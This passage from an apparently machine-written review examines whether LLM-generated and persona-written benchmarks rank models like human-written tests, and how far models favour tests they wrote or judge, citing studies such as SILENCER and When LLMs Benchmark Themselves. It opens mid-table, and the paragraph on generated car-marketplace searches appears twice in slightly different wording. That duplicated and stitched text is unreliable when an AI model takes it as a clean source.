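| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.753 | 0.456 | 0.276 | 0.251 |
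| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.253 | 0.418 | 0.544 | 0.729 |

The highest rank correlation, 0.923, is for multiple-choice questions written by Llama 4 Maverick alone. The accuracy correlation of 0.743 is for an ensemble of multiple-choice questions written by five models. The rank correlation uses each tested model's average score across all 12 question sets. The accuracy correlation is a Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, and it uses each model's score on each set separately. A ranking based on all 12 sets may therefore be much more reliable than a ranking based on any one of them.

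The 0.923 is also the highest result among 13 generators. Someone building a test in a new field, with no human-written test for comparison, would not know which generator to choose. The most capable model isn't always the best choice, since GPT-4.1 did worse than the much smaller Gemma 3 27B. GPT-4.1 mini put so much detail into its questions that nearly every model got nearly everything right, which left little difference in scores to rank the models by.

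Llama 4 Maverick rewrote most of the human-written questions so that they made sense without the passage, and added wrong options for the multiple-choice version. For example, "What day was the game played on?" became a longer question that named Super Bowl 50, the stadium and the city. This rewriting makes the human questions more like generated ones and could favour Llama 4 Maverick as a generator. Majurski and Matuszek report minimally different results when two other models did the rewriting, so any advantage to Llama 4 Maverick is probably small.

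A further test avoids some of these problems. Majurski and Matuszek had an open-weight OpenAI model write questions from free textbooks in six subjects, then compared the results with those for the same subjects in MMLU-Pro, an established knowledge test. The rank correlation was 0.83 and the accuracy correlation was 0.78, even though they had not matched the topics. They checked 120 of the generated questions by hand and found 111 fully accurate.

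### Why agreement varies

Grounding, or giving the generator a source text, does not ensure that generated tests rank models the same way human-written tests do. All three studies used grounding, and rankings still changed in two of them. A textbook helps a generator write correct answers, and real work files could do the same for occupational tasks, but neither determines whether the questions resemble the ones people would write.

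The type of task probably matters more. Majurski and Matuszek got their best results with factual multiple-choice questions. For the ensemble, rank correlation fell from 0.907 to 0.610 when the questions were open-ended and a judge scored the answers. The RAG systems also wrote free-form answers. A model's style and the judge's preferences affect the score more on open-ended tasks.

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave generators quotas for topic, format and difficulty in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. The generated tests preserved a reference ranking of models much better in some of these subjects and their variants than in others. A domain quota can therefore ensure that a subject is covered without ensuring that its questions rank models correctly.

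The wide spread of model ability also raises Majurski and Matuszek's correlation, because GPT-4.1 will outscore a 3-billion-parameter model on almost any knowledge test. They say their method is not yet suitable for frontier models.

*EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on newer and more closely matched models. In the study, five AI agents wrote cheap substitutes for two expensive tests of coding and command-line work, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each agent had 16 hours and could see how seven models had performed on the original test. The final comparison added three models the agents had not seen, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

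The best rank correlations were 0.59 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.47 for Terminal-Bench, both from tests that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote. The best substitutes ordered 62% and 69% of model pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In *RehearsalBench*, which used different models and a different reference, ranking models by price alone ordered 67% of pairs correctly. Older generators therefore do not fully explain the weak results of 2025.

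Six of the ten substitutes also shrank the differences between models to less than half their original size. A test tuned to known models can still misrank unseen ones. One substitute for SWE-bench Verified ordered 70% of pairs correctly among the seven known models, but only 14% of pairs that included an unseen one.

### What this implies for persona-written tests

A search for studies that compare model rankings on persona-written and human-written tests found none, including among work from 2026. Three studies come close.

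*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) tested models on existing question sets rewritten in the styles of 1,200 personas. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, styles that lowered one model's score tended to lower the others' too (a correlation of 0.84), so a change of style should leave the ranking largely intact. On CosmosQA, a test of common sense, the correlation was 0.07. The personas changed only the wording of the questions, so these results don't measure the effect of letting personas choose the task.

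*Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* gives personas to the judges instead of the task writer. It found that the scores shifted but the overall ranking of the search systems stayed mostly the same.

In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) used personas to write searches for a British car marketplace. They used the searches to train software that turns queries into filters, not to rank models. The generated searches averaged 17.6 words. Those in the human-written test set, by people recruited through a university, averaged 14.3, while real users' searches averaged 4.8. In length, at least, the human-written test was closer to the generated searches than to real use. Agreement between a generated test and a human-written one therefore doesn't show that either matches real use.

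The queries in the human-written test were closer to the generated queries than to real users' queries, at least in length. Agreement between a generated test and a human-written one therefore doesn't show that either matches the target distribution.

Persona-written work tasks usually don't meet the conditions behind the correlation of 0.923. They seldom start from a source document, their answers are free-form, and builders often use them to compare leading models. Such a test would probably still separate strong models from weak ones, but its ranking of the leading models deserves much less trust.

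A builder can compare persona-written tasks with human-written ones in one or two domains. Pharmacists and port managers could write 100 tasks, and at least ten models, several of them close competitors, could attempt both sets. The builder should also split the human-written tasks into random halves and compare the model rankings from each half. If those rankings have a rank correlation of only 0.8, a similar correlation between the persona-written and human-written rankings would be a good result.

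## Swapping the generator: does a model score better on tasks it wrote?

A model that writes a test may have an advantage when it takes that test, which researchers call *self-bias*. It may choose subjects it handles well, phrase questions in a way it can easily follow, or put its own mistakes into the answer key. Self-bias could explain some of the differences between rankings from generated and human-written tests, as van Elburg and colleagues suspected for GPT-4o. Researchers can check for it by changing the generator and seeing which models gain. Most experiments of this kind don't use personas, and the one that swaps generators in a persona pipeline uses models from only one company.

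### Measuring the advantage

Comparing a model's raw scores on two tests can't reveal self-bias, because one test may simply be easier. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test:

self-bias = (score ÷ reference average on the model's own test) − (score ÷ reference average on a human-written test)

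As an invented example, suppose a model scores 72 on a test it wrote, where the reference models average 60, and 55 on a human-written test, where they average 50. Its relative scores are 1.2 and 1.1, so its self-bias is the difference, 0.1. Without that self-bias, it would have scored 66 on its own test.

Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write tests in mathematics and language understanding without using personas. All seven then took every test. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or about 6 and 3.5 points on a test with an average score of 60.

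Some models did relatively worse on generated tests in general than on the human-written one, probably because their training data included the human-written questions. A statistical check flagged two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. This makes the self-bias estimates for individual models unreliable. It doesn't affect the averages, because the seven models were also the reference group, so their relative scores on the human-written test average exactly 1 regardless of which models were trained on the questions.

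### Wrong answers in the key

Yuan and colleagues then measured three possible sources of self-bias separately.

| Source | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Human-written questions with the model's own answer key | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Question domain | The model's questions, with new wording and a new answer key | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
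| Style | Human-written questions that the model has reworded | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three rows. In mathematics that sum is 0.137, more than the total self-bias of 0.103, so the three effects don't add up to the total. Ideally, people would have reworded and answered the questions for the second row, but OpenAI's o3-mini did, so that row depends on another model's style and mistakes.

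Wrong labels help the model that wrote them because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the generator's answer key wrongly lists a certain tablet as a substitute for the pharmacist's injection. The generator will probably give the same answer when it takes the test and be marked correct, while a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. o3-mini judged about 12% of the labels to be wrong, so this could raise a generator's score on its own tasks considerably.

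Yuan and colleagues also prove that models agree with their own labels more, on average, than with labels from a random model in the group. If p_i(y) is the probability that model i gives answer y to a question, the difference for T models is

(1 / 2T²) Σ (p_i(y) − p_j(y))²

where the sum runs over all answers and all pairs of models. A sum of squares can't be negative, and this one is zero only if all the models answer alike. The result holds for the group's average, so a particular model may gain nothing.

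Persona-written work tasks often have no answer key, but many have scoring criteria written by the same generator that wrote the task. A mistake about the tablets could enter those criteria as easily as it could enter an answer key. The study covered only questions with fixed answers, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be on tasks scored by such criteria.

### Mixing several generators

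The *SILENCER* method has four remedies:

1. The generators pool their lists of topics and other question features, and each one works from a merged list.
2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
3. The original generator looks at the other models' answers and reasoning, then reconsiders its label.
4. The final test takes questions from every generator, with more from those whose tests give results similar to the mixed test's.

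The table shows the effect on self-bias and on the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests. The starting values differ slightly from those above because these runs used random groups of generators and a larger pool of reference models.

| Version of the test | Mathematics: self-bias | Mathematics: correlation | Language: self-bias | Language: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
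| Original | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| With remedies 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| Also mixing generators equally | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| Also weighting the generators | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

Across three subjects and two ways of writing questions, the full method raised the average correlation from 0.655 to 0.833 and cut average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. It used about 30% more tokens.

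Most of the reduction in self-bias came from mixing generators, and much of that is dilution. If five generators each write a fifth of the test, a bias of 0.100 shrinks to about 0.02 even if the questions are no better. Weighting made almost no difference with three generators (0.030 compared with 0.031) and a slightly larger one with seven (0.005 compared with 0.008), so a builder with little money should start by mixing.

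Mixing generators can't add a kind of task that they all miss, and weighting them could make coverage worse. A generator gets less weight if its test ranks models unusually, whether because its questions are unreliable or because it is the only one that writes a certain kind of task, such as requests about half-remembered songs.

### Writing the test and judging it

In many pipelines, the generator or a related model also scores the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich studied this in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Their main test was translation. Each model wrote 200 texts for each language direction, all three models translated every text, and the model that wrote the texts scored the translations. The prompts contained no personas but specified a topic, length and style for each text to make the set diverse.

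The table gives each model's average rank on translations into English from Bemba, Aymara, Kurdish and Luo. The best rank is 1, and tied models share the better rank.

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own benchmark, so anyone relying on a single benchmark would have picked the model that wrote it. Xu and colleagues measure self-bias as a model's rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two. For Claude, that is 1.12 − 1.67, or −0.55, where a negative number means the model ranks better on its own benchmark. This measure assumes the other two benchmarks are unbiased, but they may be biased as well.

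Xu and colleagues also tested the two roles separately. They scored translations of the generated texts with MetricX, an existing translation metric, so that only the bias from writing the test remained. They then had the three models judge translations of human-written texts, so that only the bias from judging remained.

| Model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
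| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judges the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

They conclude that the two biases compound, because every model favoured itself more when it both wrote and judged the texts than when it only wrote them. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves most when they only judged. The judge-only results use different texts, so this comparison is rough. Still, all three models showed more bias as judges than as writers, so a builder who can replace only one of the two should probably replace the judge.

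Choosing less similar texts reduced the writing bias. From each model's 200 texts, Xu and colleagues took the 50 that shared the most character sequences with the model's other texts and the 50 that shared the fewest. The bias went from −0.240 in the first group to −0.170 in the second for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.205 to 0.045 for Claude. When the models also judged, the improvement for GPT-4.1 was not significant (−0.280 to −0.265), which suggests that more varied texts don't correct a judge's bias.

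Texts were also easier to translate when a model wrote them together with a reference translation. When Gemini wrote only a Bemba text, the translations had an average error score of 8.49. When it also wrote a reference translation in the same reply, the score fell to 2.73. The effect was much smaller for the other two models. A generator that writes a task and its solution together might similarly avoid tasks it can't solve, although this experiment involved only translation.

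### Less bias in English and Korean

These results come from languages in which the models write poorly. In Aymara and Bemba, 22% of Gemini's texts were badly repetitive. In one, Gemini repeated an Aymara word dozens of times, then translated the passage into an ordinary English sentence about mobile phones. The other models were less likely than Gemini to remove such repetition from its texts, which gave Gemini an advantage it would rarely have in English.

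Xu and colleagues also tested open-ended chat questions. Each model wrote questions and judged all three models' answers. The table shows self-bias by question language.

| Language | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

In English and Korean, four of the six values are close to zero. The other two are for GPT-4.1, whose bias is about the same in all three languages.

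Ties distort these figures a little. On Claude's English benchmark, Claude ranked almost the same as on the other two benchmarks, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 ranked 0.140 and 0.170 worse, so Claude gained about 0.15 of a rank on them. On GPT-4.1's English benchmark, all three models ranked better than elsewhere, so part of GPT-4.1's −0.205 isn't due to self-bias. After correcting for this, every model has a slight advantage on its own benchmarks in English and Korean, of 0.04 to 0.15 of a rank, compared with 0.14 to 0.58 in Bemba.

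The English result is more relevant to most persona-written tasks than the Bemba one. The chat prompt even specified a type of writer and their writing proficiency, which is close to a crude persona. The English result suggests that self-bias is a minor problem for English chat questions from strong models. But the bias may also be small because the test is too easy to separate the models. Xu and colleagues found this in Chinese-to-English translation, where average scores ranged from 5.5 to 6 out of 6 and left little room for favouritism. There is more room for it in long work tasks because models often fail them.

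A lack of self-bias also doesn't make a question realistic. One English prompt asks, in verse, what "unseen current" shapes the City of London's "final line", which few users would ask an assistant.

### Four generators in a persona pipeline

AgentSynth writes computer tasks from Persona Hub personas. Xie and colleagues reran its whole pipeline with the same prompts, but with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 in place of GPT-4.1 as the generator. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 then attempted each set of tasks, using the same agent software. These are their success rates, averaged here over the six difficulty levels.

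| Generator | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.0% | 27.7% | 10.7 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.0% | 27.7% | 10.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 13.0% | 24.7% | 11.7 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 14.3% | 24.3% | 10.0 points |

GPT-5.1 scored highest with every generator and at every level. If models did better on their own tasks, its lead should be larger on tasks written by GPT-5.1 than on those written by GPT-4.1, but it was 0.7 points smaller. The published rates are consistent with 50 tasks per level, which may be too few to detect an advantage of a few points.

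All the generators and both evaluated models came from OpenAI. If tasks written by one developer's models favour that developer's other models, both evaluated models would have benefited, and the gap between them wouldn't show it. Xie and colleagues tested a Claude model on GPT-4.1's tasks elsewhere in the paper but left it out of the swap. Because there were only two evaluated models, and they were so far apart in ability, their order was also unlikely to change.

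The pipeline also lacks the main source of self-bias that Yuan and colleagues found, because its verifier model scores attempts without an answer key. The result is therefore less relevant to pipelines where the generator writes the scoring criteria.

Both evaluated models did slightly worse on tasks generated by GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Xie and colleagues suggest that stronger generators may write harder or more diverse tasks. Harder tasks seem likely, since the pipeline keeps only tasks that the generator's own agent can complete, and a stronger agent can complete harder ones. Xie and colleagues don't report whether the new sets covered more kinds of task.

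### Changing the judge, or the topic as well

Some benchmarks change the judge and keep the tasks. *DeepResearchEval* uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its main judge, and Google's research agent, which runs on the same model, came first. To check for favouritism, the team had GPT-5 score the reports too. GPT-5 gave much lower scores, but seven of the nine agents kept their ranks and the other two swapped places. Google's agent stayed first, but its lead over second place shrank from 0.98 points to 0.56. OpenAI's agent stayed third, so GPT-5 didn't raise its own developer's rank.

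This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on which of the two models does the scoring. It doesn't show whether the choice of task writer matters, because GPT-5-mini wrote all the personas and tasks. If those tasks suited OpenAI's agent, the agent would have had the same advantage under both judges. GPT-5 also seems to have scored with Gemini's criteria and weights, so criteria that suited Gemini could have helped it both times.

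Changing the judge sometimes changes the winner. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether assistants go beyond what the user asked for, had three judges score the same answers in 50 conversations against the same criteria. GPT-5.5 came first with GPT-5.4 as the judge, while Qwen3.5-397B came first with either Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, used two models to write tasks, but each wrote about different topics. They tested 49 models on emotional-support conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios on general distress, relationships, loneliness and major life changes, and GPT-5.4 wrote those on grief, trauma and identity. Each topic had 30 scenarios, usually spread over five or six personas. Huang and colleagues describe using two writers as a robustness check.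 But if Claude models did better on loneliness than on grief, the reason could be the writer or the topic. Having both models write scenarios for every topic would have separated these effects.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the main judge and one of the evaluated models. As judge, it scored Sonnet 4.6 1.42 points higher than its predecessor, on a ten-point scale, at holding back unwanted advice. The gap was 1.00 with GPT-5.4 as judge and 0.38 with GLM-5. All three judged the same conversations, so the three gaps differ because of the judges, and any advantage Sonnet 4.6 got from the scenarios would be included in all of them.

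### What a persona could change

None of these studies compared self-bias with and without personas, but a persona could plausibly reduce the self-bias due to question domain, one of the three sources that Yuan and colleagues measured. A generator that tends to write questions about software has to write about something else if the persona is a port manager. This works best if the personas come from outside the generator, since a model that generates its own may produce occupations it handles well.

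A shared list of personas would probably reduce self-bias only slightly. The closest remedy tested in *SILENCER* is a shared list of topics and question features, which works in much the same way. On its own, it reduced self-bias from 0.121 to 0.118 in mathematics and from 0.080 to 0.075 in language understanding.

Personas might also reduce the part of self-bias due to style, especially if they come with concrete instructions about wording. Having other models reword the questions lowered self-bias to 0.107 in mathematics but made no difference on a common-sense test. A persona may have less effect than rewording, because the generator still writes every word. Its imitation of a pharmacist's writing may be just as recognisable as its usual style, and models from the same developer may produce a similar imitation.

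Wrong labels were by far the largest of the three effects, and they would remain even if personas completely removed the other two, domain and style. Expert personas could lead to more wrong labels by getting the generator to write about subjects it knows less well. To catch a mistake about the tablets, the builder needs to check the scoring criteria with a pharmacist, a reliable reference work or at least a model from another developer.
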